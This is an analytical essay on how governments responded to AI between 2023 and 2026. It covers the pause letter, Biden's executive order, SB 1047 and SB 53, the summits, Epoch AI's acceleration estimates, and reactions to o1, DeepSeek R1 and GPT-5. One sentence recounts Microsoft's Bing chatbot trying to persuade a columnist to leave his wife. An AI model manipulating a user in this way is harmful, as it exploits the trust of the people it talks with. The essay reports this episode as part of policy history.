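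Barnett thought the events of 2023 contradicted the assumption. Within a year there had been hearings, a summit, an executive order and open letters from prominent scientists, while AI was still nearly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He reasoned that a dangerous technology would attract even more attention. He also thought the timing suggested that the main cause of the attention was the new language models rather than any special effort by campaigners.

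From this he forecast that capabilities would rise "continuously and noticeably" over years, so people could see each model's faults, study them and take expert advice. Governments would then tighten the rules by default as AI improved. He put the chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models by 2035 at 60% to 90%.

Barnett worried that governments would regulate in haste. He gave the example of a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they infringed no copyright. He advised campaigners to work on the quality of regulation, since he expected plenty of it anyway.

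Critics replied that the policies of 2023 took enormous effort by organised groups, many of them concerned with catastrophic risks. The critics concluded that campaigning works and should continue.

The Future of Life Institute's open letters suggest that campaigning alone does not explain the 2023 response. The institute organised a letter on AI safety in 2015, with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among the signatories, but Schiff found that American strategy documents from the following years rarely mentioned such warnings. Politicians quoted the institute's 2023 letter within weeks. That letter made a much stronger demand, which helped it get noticed, but the main difference was that readers could now try the technology themselves.

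The models weren't enough to cause the response either. If they had been, governments would have reacted to ChatGPT in December 2022 and to GPT-4 in March, and in similar ways. Britain, for instance, changed course only after scientists and company heads publicly warned about AI that spring.

One participant in the discussion suggested China as a test, since campaigners against extinction risk have much less influence there. China also made rules for generative AI, and the EU proposed its AI Act before such campaigners had much of an audience, so governments didn't need them to regulate AI. But China's rules concentrate on political content, whereas Biden's order required reports on the training of very powerful models. The same participant thought that, without people worried about catastrophe, the order would have looked more like the earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This evidence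 suggests that model launches largely determined when governments paid attention, and that people with prepared arguments had more influence over what governments then did.

Barnett's forecast is less secure than his account of 2023, because attention doesn't have to lead to stricter rules. In the United States, concern stayed high, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes federal policy as moving towards deregulation, even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. The forecast also depends on politicians noticing the important advances. One observer of the Bletchley summit reported almost no discussion of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and guessed that they still worked too badly for officials to imagine what better ones could do, as had happened with GPT-3.

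### Who gained from the attention

Barnett and his critics both treated political attention as basically good. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) are much less positive in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*. They agree that ChatGPT was a focusing event, but argue that it sped up the concentration of power in the largest technology companies. They add a fourth stream, technology, to Kingdon's three, and these companies dominate it because they own the infrastructure. The companies also influence the other three streams by helping to define the problem, proposing solutions and lobbying the politicians who choose between them.

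*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) extends Kingdon's idea of the policy entrepreneur to companies that can work in every stream and at every stage of policymaking. According to the National University of Singapore's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, Taeihagh and his colleagues had expected more conflict between companies and governments, but found that enthusiasm for generative AI had brought them closer.

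Several events of 2023 fit this interpretation. Company heads advised the White House and Downing Street on their own products, and their July promises left out the models already on sale. Other events don't fit it well. IBM opposed the licensing agency that Altman wanted, so the companies were not united, and the EU adopted binding duties for developers despite heavy lobbying. The companies' influence is also older than ChatGPT. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's power as having grown over the past decade. The launch could have increased that power, but unlike public opinion, it was not measured before and after.

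### The technopanic reading

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that the reaction was out of proportion. They call it a technopanic, an intense public and political response to a new technology, and argue that it relied on frightening language that could push politicians into rules that stifle useful innovation. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023) made a similar case, placing AI in a cycle of alarm that goes back to the printing press and advising governments to hold off regulating.

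Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that AI can do real harm, but they complain that extinction got most of the attention while other risks got little. In their account, the first articles about ChatGPT were about students who cheated, and the turning point came in February 2023, when *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The story became one of the most read in the newspaper's history. Newspapers then competed for alarming headlines, and by June *Time* magazine had "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

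This chronology fits Pew's finding that concern had not risen by mid-December. It also makes the ChatGPT launch less important than it usually appears, because the turning point was Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, so Roose had used the stronger model a month before OpenAI announced it. The Swiss results also give some support to the idea of a panic, since people turned against uses of AI that had not changed.

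"Panic" is a poor description of the whole reaction, though. Panics usually subside, but American concern was as high in June 2026 as in August 2023. Only a minority of the Swedish newspaper coverage was about extinction. The local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed mostly expected more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and the policy they supported most was stricter data privacy (80%). The state laws of 2023 were also modest. Fear of extinction influenced the open letters and the Bletchley summit much more than it influenced ordinary legislation, and neither the letters nor the summit restricted any products.

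### What would probably have come anyway

Some of the 2023 response to AI would have happened without the launch. The EU would have passed some version of its AI Act, and China would have gone on regulating AI-generated content. American states would have continued to legislate on privacy, profiling and police use of AI, and the federal guidelines on AI risk were already due. Biden would probably have issued some order on discrimination and the government's own use of AI. Legislators would have introduced more bills each year, though the number in the states probably wouldn't have grown anywhere near fivefold.

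Other parts of the response are hard to imagine in 2023 without a widely known product. The pause letter and the July commitments both used GPT-4 as their reference point. The summit, the AI safety institutes and the reporting rule for very large models all depended on heads of government caring about the most advanced models, which hardly any did before 2023. The sudden growth in support for regulation among Republican officials also seems unlikely without such products, although the surveys can't show which product mattered most.

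The 2023 response depended less on ChatGPT itself than on chatbots in general. GPT-4 was already in testing, Google had LaMDA, and some company would almost certainly have released a popular chatbot within a year or two. Even so, a delay could have changed the results, because policy depends on who is in office and which laws can still be amended. Rishi Sunak, who called the Bletchley summit, lost power in July 2024. The European Parliament fixed its position on the AI Act in June 2023. If the first popular chatbot had appeared a year later than ChatGPT did, the Parliament would have voted before most of its members had used one, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models might have been left to the later regulation that EU governments had planned.

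## 2024 and 2025: what remained of the 2023 response

Many of the 2023 measures were promises, executive actions or plans for later laws, so a new government or a change in public mood could easily undo them. In 1972, the American economist Anthony Downs had described how such moods tend to change.

### The issue-attention cycle

Downs's 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology", which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length, tried to explain why Americans had suddenly become worried about the environment. Their views had changed much faster than the environment had, which is close to the puzzle that AI poses. Downs argued that public attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages:

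1. **Before the problem is recognised.** Conditions may be bad and some experts alarmed, but the public takes little interest.
2. **Alarm and enthusiasm.** Dramatic events make people notice the problem, and they expect to solve it quickly.
3. **Recognition of cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the way things are.
4. **Decline.** People become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue competes for their attention.
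5. **After the problem.** Interest is low, with occasional revivals, but the institutions and programmes created at the peak almost always persist.

He expected this mainly for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. AI clearly has powerful beneficiaries, but it fits the last condition poorly because companies keep releasing products that make news.

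Downs relied on his own impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the pattern in 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas that allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, although general growth in government may account for some of that.

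Peters and Hogwood also distinguished three outcomes for an organisation founded at the peak. A government may keep it with the same task, abolish it, or replace it with another that works on similar problems. Replacement was very common, and was also common in AI policy.

### Congress after the Insight Forums

In May 2024, Chuck Schumer and three other senators published a "roadmap" based on the closed-door Insight Forums. It called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI but left most regulation to the Senate's committees. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk AI systems and personal data then stalled, despite support from both parties.

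Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the forums themselves, since neither the press nor the public could learn from them what the proposals were or why they mattered. The two had objected to the closed format in June 2023, before the first forum met. But secrecy is a weak explanation, because Richard Blumenthal's hearings were public and the licensing plan he and Josh Hawley proposed got no further.

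Jacobson and colleagues offer a more general explanation. In their account, the parties' early cooperation on AI in state legislatures became harder to sustain as AI got tied to issues that already divided them, lobbying became better organised, and legislators moved from study groups to stricter rules. This is close to Downs's third stage. Jacobson and colleagues' account of later years is more tentative because the legislative debates they studied in detail ended in 2022.

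Congress did pass one notable AI measure, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them on request. Unlike the dangers discussed at Bletchley, the harm was obvious and victims could testify about it.

There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late 2026. A bipartisan House draft released in June, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have barred states from regulating model development for three years. It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft went further and would have let the government stop a model's release, according to *Senate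 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Hickenlooper's party had just won majorities in both chambers when his office (2026) complained in a November 19 letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and proposed a select committee on AI.

### The veto of SB 1047

With Congress deadlocked, California came closest to a binding American AI safety law. Senator Scott Wiener had published an outline in September 2023, at the height of attention to AI, and introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophic harm, adopt safeguards and be able to shut the models down. A new state board would have overseen the rules.

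*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the legislature passed the bill and that technology companies lobbied intensely against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was being used for something risky.

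Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. In the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI. Downs's third stage describes this fairly well, because the governor accepted that there was a problem but objected to the cost of a broad solution in a state that, by his count, was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

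In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener replied that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Biden's reporting requirement was binding, but it restricted nothing and had less than four months left. The veto turned out to matter less than the work of a group of experts that included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Newsom had also asked them to help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

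### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July, so no new model prompted the decision. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

Agencies had already carried out much of the order, because most of its instructions to them had deadlines within a year. Guidelines that the standards agency had published under it stayed available. The requirement to report on very large models, which rested only on the president's order, ended after less than fifteen months. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal to turn it into quarterly reporting never became a final rule.

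The US AI Safety Institute survived in another form. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said its standards would no longer limit innovators. Less than a year later, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected users, the department assigned the center to review new models before release, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports. Peters and Hogwood would call this a succession. The administration rejected the institute's original purpose but kept an organisation that could take it up again.

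### From Bletchley to Seoul and Paris

The next summit after Bletchley was in Seoul in May 2024. The agenda covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety, but participants made more precise promises than those at Bletchley. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish frameworks defining which risks from their models would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Several governments agreed to connect their safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November.

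The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and most of the sixteen companies had published one by then. The French hosts, who called the meeting an "AI Action Summit", were more interested in investment. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors.

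About sixty countries signed a final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain, which had started the summit series fifteen months earlier, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

Each host set its summit's date months ahead and chose a theme that suited its own interests, rather than responding to particular launches. Bletchley's lasting result was the scientific report commissioned there, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and a second followed in early 2026.

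### What lasted in Britain and the EU

Labour won the British election of July 2024 and kept the institute that the previous government had founded, including its testing work. It also promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

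The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models were harder to undo, because changing them would have required another EU law. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties began to apply a year later. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Developers that did not sign still had to obey the Act, and under its timetable the Commission could fine them from August 2026.

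In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone many of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but left the main duties of model developers on schedule. The part of the law most influenced by ChatGPT therefore took effect sooner than much of the original 2021 proposal. Supporters of the Act also had reason to worry about its strength because the Commission was promising to simplify digital regulation more broadly, but the Act remained in force, unlike Biden's order, which had been revoked.

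### State laws without a launch

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish how they test for and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general enforces the law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Unlike SB 1047, it did not create a new board or require developers to be able to shut their models down.

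*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) traces the law to the report of the experts Newsom had convened after the veto. The bill's dates also make a product launch an unlikely cause. Wiener introduced it in early January 2025, before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He added the main transparency duties in July, after the experts' final report in June and before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The legislature's usual mid-September deadline for finishing bills explains the timing of the signature better than any product does.

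New York's RAISE Act followed a similar route. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. She had first asked to replace the whole text with that of California's weaker law. She and the legislature then used that law as the base and added a few stricter provisions, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes. The changes caused some confusion about when the act would apply. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave January 1, 2027 as the expected date, while Alston & Bird gave March 2026 and Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gave July 2027.

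These laws show that policy can advance without a new focusing event. Wiener and his allies already had a text and knew the objections to it, and the governor had committed himself in writing to finding an alternative. But SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which Wiener had first outlined during the attention of 2023, so the law may be a late result of that policy window rather than evidence that windows don't matter. Launches could also have influenced legislators indirectly through the experts' report, which noted how quickly models had improved since the veto.

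Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In it, he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with this aim. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the act could face such a challenge.

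A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress overrode them. Platformer cites reports from spring 2026 that Trump officials had also urged Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills.

### How well the cycle fits

Downs's second and third stages describe 2023 and 2024 quite well. At Schumer's first forum every participant agreed that government had a role, and at Bletchley rival governments signed the same declaration. Once governments proposed specific duties, developers and their allies calculated what these would cost, first in the dispute over the AI Act and then in the one over SB 1047. By early 2025 the American and French governments were treating regulation as a greater danger than the technology.

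The fourth stage of Downs's cycle fits badly. Some heads of government lost interest, but the public did not lose interest in the way Downs described. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed after 2023, and state legislatures passed more AI laws in 2025 than in 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an exit poll from November 2026 in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question mixes worries about AI with worries about electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence of concern about the safety of models, but it does not suggest that voters had lost interest.

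AI may differ from Downs's examples because the problem kept changing. Poverty and smog were much the same after people lost interest in them. Between 2023 and 2025, AI spread into schools and offices, and people began using new forms of it, such as companion chatbots. The retreat from regulation in Washington also had a simpler cause than fatigue, which was the election of a president who opposed the policy.

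His claim about institutions held up better. Britain and the United States both kept their safety institutes under new names. The measures that disappeared or achieved the least, an executive order and a set of promises, had no staff or legal basis of their own.

### Was the window too small?

Anton Leicht, a German policy researcher, assessed this record in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* in December 2024, after the veto and Trump's election but before the revocation. Groups worried about the most advanced AI had treated ChatGPT's release as their opportunity, and Leicht concluded that the opportunity had been too small for their ambitions. He doubted that their efforts had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

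Much of his argument is about why it is hard to regulate dangers that don't exist yet. Campaigners needed vivid examples to justify strict rules, and even when they hedged carefully, busy officials remembered only the worst scenarios. Some came to believe that AI would very soon help people make biological weapons. When tests then suggested that the current risk was limited, the campaigners lost credibility. Rules against future dangers also impose burdens immediately, without visibly improving anyone's life.

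Leicht thought the campaign had also made lasting enemies. To save the AI Act, safety advocates had to defend a huge law full of provisions that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, critics of SB 1047 kept opposing the bill even after Wiener made concessions, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time. He would have preferred advocates to use the opportunity to focus on safety institutes, which met little resistance and could build the expertise and reputation to be heard when the risks became more concrete.

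Leicht acknowledged that this advice assumes a fairly smooth path to dangerous AI, with smaller harms along the way that would create new opportunities for policy. Anyone who expects a sudden leap should have pushed even harder in 2023.

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei takes a kinder view of the early laws in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He agrees that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the real risks, but argues that transparency laws were worth passing because they showed outsiders what was coming and prepared governments to respond faster. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. The company had an interest in mild rules that it could already meet, although by the time of the essay Amodei was asking for much stricter ones, including government power to block a release.

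The texts support Amodei's side. SB 1047 and then SB 53 adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order, so it outlasted the order. Newsom criticised such thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, yet he later signed SB 53, which uses one. California made the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul a legal requirement, and New York borrowed California's wording. Even the failed SB 1047 was useful, because its veto led to the expert report, which led to SB 53.

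Leicht was right that the stricter version would fail, and the American institute's revival is good evidence for his advice about institutions. His fear of lost credibility looks overstated, because the officials who had most openly mocked warnings about AI changed course within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. We cannot know whether campaigners could have got the same institutions and transparency laws without fighting for SB 1047, because the milder law was partly a compromise with people who had wanted the stricter one.

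| Result in 2023 | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Pause letter and extinction statement | No legal effect; no leading company paused |
| White House commitments | Never became law |
| Senate Insight Forums | No comprehensive federal law; drafts only |
| G7 code of conduct | Still voluntary; companies report on it through the OECD |
| Bletchley Declaration | Summits and scientific report continued, the summits with less focus on safety |
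| UK AI Safety Institute | Kept, as the AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute | Replaced by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Italy's order | Lifted in April 2023 |
| China's Interim Measures | In force, with stricter labelling rules since September 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | In force; duties began in August 2025 |

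## How reactions to o1, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 compared with their gains

AI progress sped up while governments were dropping or weakening many of the measures from 2023. The speedup came with reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can grade, such as those in mathematics and programming, so that steps leading to correct answers become more common. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on September 12, 2024.

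The launch of o1 brought the largest gain in capability since GPT-4, but politicians reacted far more strongly to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released four months later and which was slightly weaker than the full version of o1. When OpenAI's GPT-5 set a new record in August 2025, some officials in Washington concluded that they could worry less.

### The largest bend in the curve

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it compared eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that climbs towards infinity at a fixed date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models.

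A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the scores of the next six months, measured the error, then added one more model and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out any one model would change which curve did best. The pair of lines did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started well above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast.

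Several other accelerating curves forecast about as well as the pair of lines, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any exact rate. The pair of lines also had a somewhat unfair advantage, because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models mattered when it sorted the models.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily, so people who used AI for letters or advice may have seen less of a speed-up.

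Epoch AI's estimates of when progress sped up, and by how much, differ. Using models up to December 2025, it found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. With data from September 2026, it put the rates at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, whose trend line starts in September 2024.

The dates differ mainly because the two analyses fitted lines of different shapes. The earlier analysis used one line with a single bend and no gap, so the line had to steepen early to reach the reasoning models' scores. In the later analysis, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, it would meet the other line in early February 2024, only two months before the April date. April 2024 may therefore not mark any particular event, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the bend runs from March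 2023 to August 2024. The earlier analysis also shows faster growth before the bend (8 points a year against 6) because it included the weak models of late 2021, while the later one starts with GPT-4.

Over the long run, METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) revised its estimates with a larger set of tasks and also found a speed-up, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The figures with the older tasks were 165 and 109 days, so the speed-up appears in both sets, but its size depends on the tasks used. Epoch AI dated a 40% acceleration in METR's trend to October 2024, within weeks of o1's launch.

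The table compares each launch with the best model already available. The ECI scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the time horizons are from METR's older tasks.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Best earlier ECI score | 50% time horizon | Longest earlier horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 130.0 | 22 minutes | 19 minutes |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
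| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.5 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 54 min |

o1-mini, released on the same day as o1-preview, scored 136.6 and so raised the best ECI score by 6.6 points at once. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by about 7. On METR's measure the step was small, and the larger gain came with the full version of o1 in December, which reached 142.7 points and 39 minutes.

Even a specialist could not have been sure in September that a faster trend had begun. o1-mini was 4 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, which was within Epoch AI's 90% range of about 127 to 138 for the next model on that line. The full o1 was 8 points above the line, well outside that range.

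### o1 in the Senate and in California

Five days after o1's launch, the Senate subcommittee that had heard Sam Altman in 2023 held a hearing with four people who had worked in or close to the AI companies. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, called o1 the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He also said it had leapt from failing to qualify for an international student programming contest to winning a gold medal, and that AGI might be only three years away. OpenAI had described the medal result more carefully, saying that a specially trained version of o1 reached the gold-medal standard only when allowed 10,000 attempts per problem instead of 50.

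o1 did not cause the hearing. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, listed the date and the witnesses the day after the launch, and Senate committees normally give a week's notice. Neither senator who opened the session mentioned the model, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*. Richard Blumenthal spoke about faked sexual images, voice cloning and foreign interference in elections. He did bring up predictions of AGI within one to three years, but not the product that had just made them a little more believable.

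OpenAI released o1 while California's SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. The company rated the model a "medium" risk for helping people make biological and similar weapons, higher than any of its earlier models. Benzinga reported that Yoshua Bengio responded by stressing how urgent laws like SB 1047 were. Newsom vetoed the bill 17 days after the launch. He complained that thresholds based on size could miss smaller models, and o1 gave this some support, since o1-mini scored slightly higher than the larger o1-preview.

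Specialists in government paid more attention. The American and British safety institutes tested the full o1 before its release in December, under agreements that predated the model. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argues that the debate on regulation would have been vastly different without GPT-4, o1 and its successor o3. That is plausible for officials who followed AI closely, but such influence is slow and hard to trace.

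Most other people had little chance to see o1's gains. At first, paying subscribers could send o1-preview only 30 messages a week, and free users could send none. Its advantage showed in difficult mathematics and programming, where few people could have judged the answers. Some commentators thought that AI was nearing the limits of its improvement. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds it ironic that Epoch AI's faster trend began while people were saying that pretraining, the main training on large amounts of text, was reaching its limits.

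### DeepSeek R1 and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It was the same kind of model as o1, but anyone could use it for free, watch it reason step by step and download the model itself.

The political reaction to DeepSeek R1 came a week after its release. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and on January 26 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment." The next day, investors sold technology shares, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. President Trump said R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

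Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957, was the first satellite in orbit, and it led the United States to found NASA and spend heavily on science education. R1, by contrast, was neither the first reasoning model nor the best. It scored 3 points below o1 on the ECI and 2.6 points below the reasoning trend for its date, a gap equal to a little over two months of progress. Its time horizon was slightly shorter than that of an October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

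The reported training cost alarmed investors more. Many news outlets reported that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million, which suggested that AI companies might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. The figure came from a paper on DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model from which the company had made R1. DeepSeek had multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

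### How far DeepSeek was from the expected cost

Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied within days that DeepSeek's costs were about what people in the industry should have expected. In his calculation, reported by Data Center Dynamics, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so a model equal to GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper by early 2025. He thought V3 was worse than those models by a factor of about two on the scaling curve that relates training effort to quality. Together, these two factors meant V3 could cost an eighth as much and still be on trend. Willison quotes his conclusion that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

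*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, objects that Amodei compared V3 with the wrong model. He dated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its first release in June 2024, but the version that was clearly better at tasks such as coding came out in October. The post also argues that Chinese open models were on their own curve, which had caught up with the American one and might soon pass it.

Epoch AI's scores partly support the first objection. V3 scored 133.1, between the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) and the October version (134.3). If V3 was at least as good as the June version, Amodei's factor of two no longer applies, and the expected saving is only about fourfold. He put the cost of training Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was perhaps four to nine times cheaper. A fourfold saving would be on trend, and a ninefold saving would be about seven months ahead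 of it. DeepSeek was efficient, but it did not cause the collapse in costs that investors feared.

The prediction about China's curve has not come true so far. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only five weeks after the first better model came out. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, more than four months after an American company released a model with a higher ECI score.

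Amodei told ChinaTalk that much of the misunderstanding came from people who had missed the earlier steps and paid attention only because DeepSeek was Chinese. But V3 was also Chinese, cheap and open, and *Dario Amodei — On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a summary of his essay, reports that he found its engineering more interesting than R1's. Yet V3's release in late December drew nothing like the same public reaction. A Chinese developer may have been necessary for the January alarm over R1, but it wasn't enough without a popular app and reasoning that people could watch.

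### A reaction that favoured racing

R1's arrival met Birkland's criteria for a focusing event better than ChatGPT's had. The stock market loss was sudden, it hurt identifiable investors and companies, everyone learned of it at once, and nobody in American industry had planned it. But because the harm was commercial, officials saw the problem mainly as a shrinking American lead rather than as unsafe AI.

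David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. Trump had revoked it on the day DeepSeek released R1, so Sacks was using the launch to defend a decision already made. Josh Hawley, who had proposed licences for powerful models in 2023, introduced a bill on January 29 to cut off American AI trade and research with China. House members from both parties proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices, and Texas, Taiwan and Australia imposed similar bans by early February. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service over its handling of personal data, much as it had blocked ChatGPT.

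The bans and the Italian order restricted a product because of where users' data went, and did not require any developer to test a model for dangerous abilities. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, complains that DeepSeek had skipped safety testing and that nobody took this into account when comparing it with American companies. Even Amodei, who worried about catastrophic risks, responded mainly by arguing for stricter limits on selling chips to China.

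### GPT-5 and the talk of a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 to both paying and free users on August 7, 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* that Altman compared it to a PhD-level expert and called it a significant step towards AGI. He had also advertised the launch with a picture of the Death Star, the giant weapon from *Star Wars*, according to The Week's *GPT-5*.

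GPT-5 "landed with a thud", in the words of Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Users complained that it struggled with basic tasks and that they could no longer choose older models such as GPT-4o. Many also disliked its colder manner. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch, according to Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (2025). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thought the errors were much like those of every earlier model and that people reacted more strongly this time because they had expected so much.

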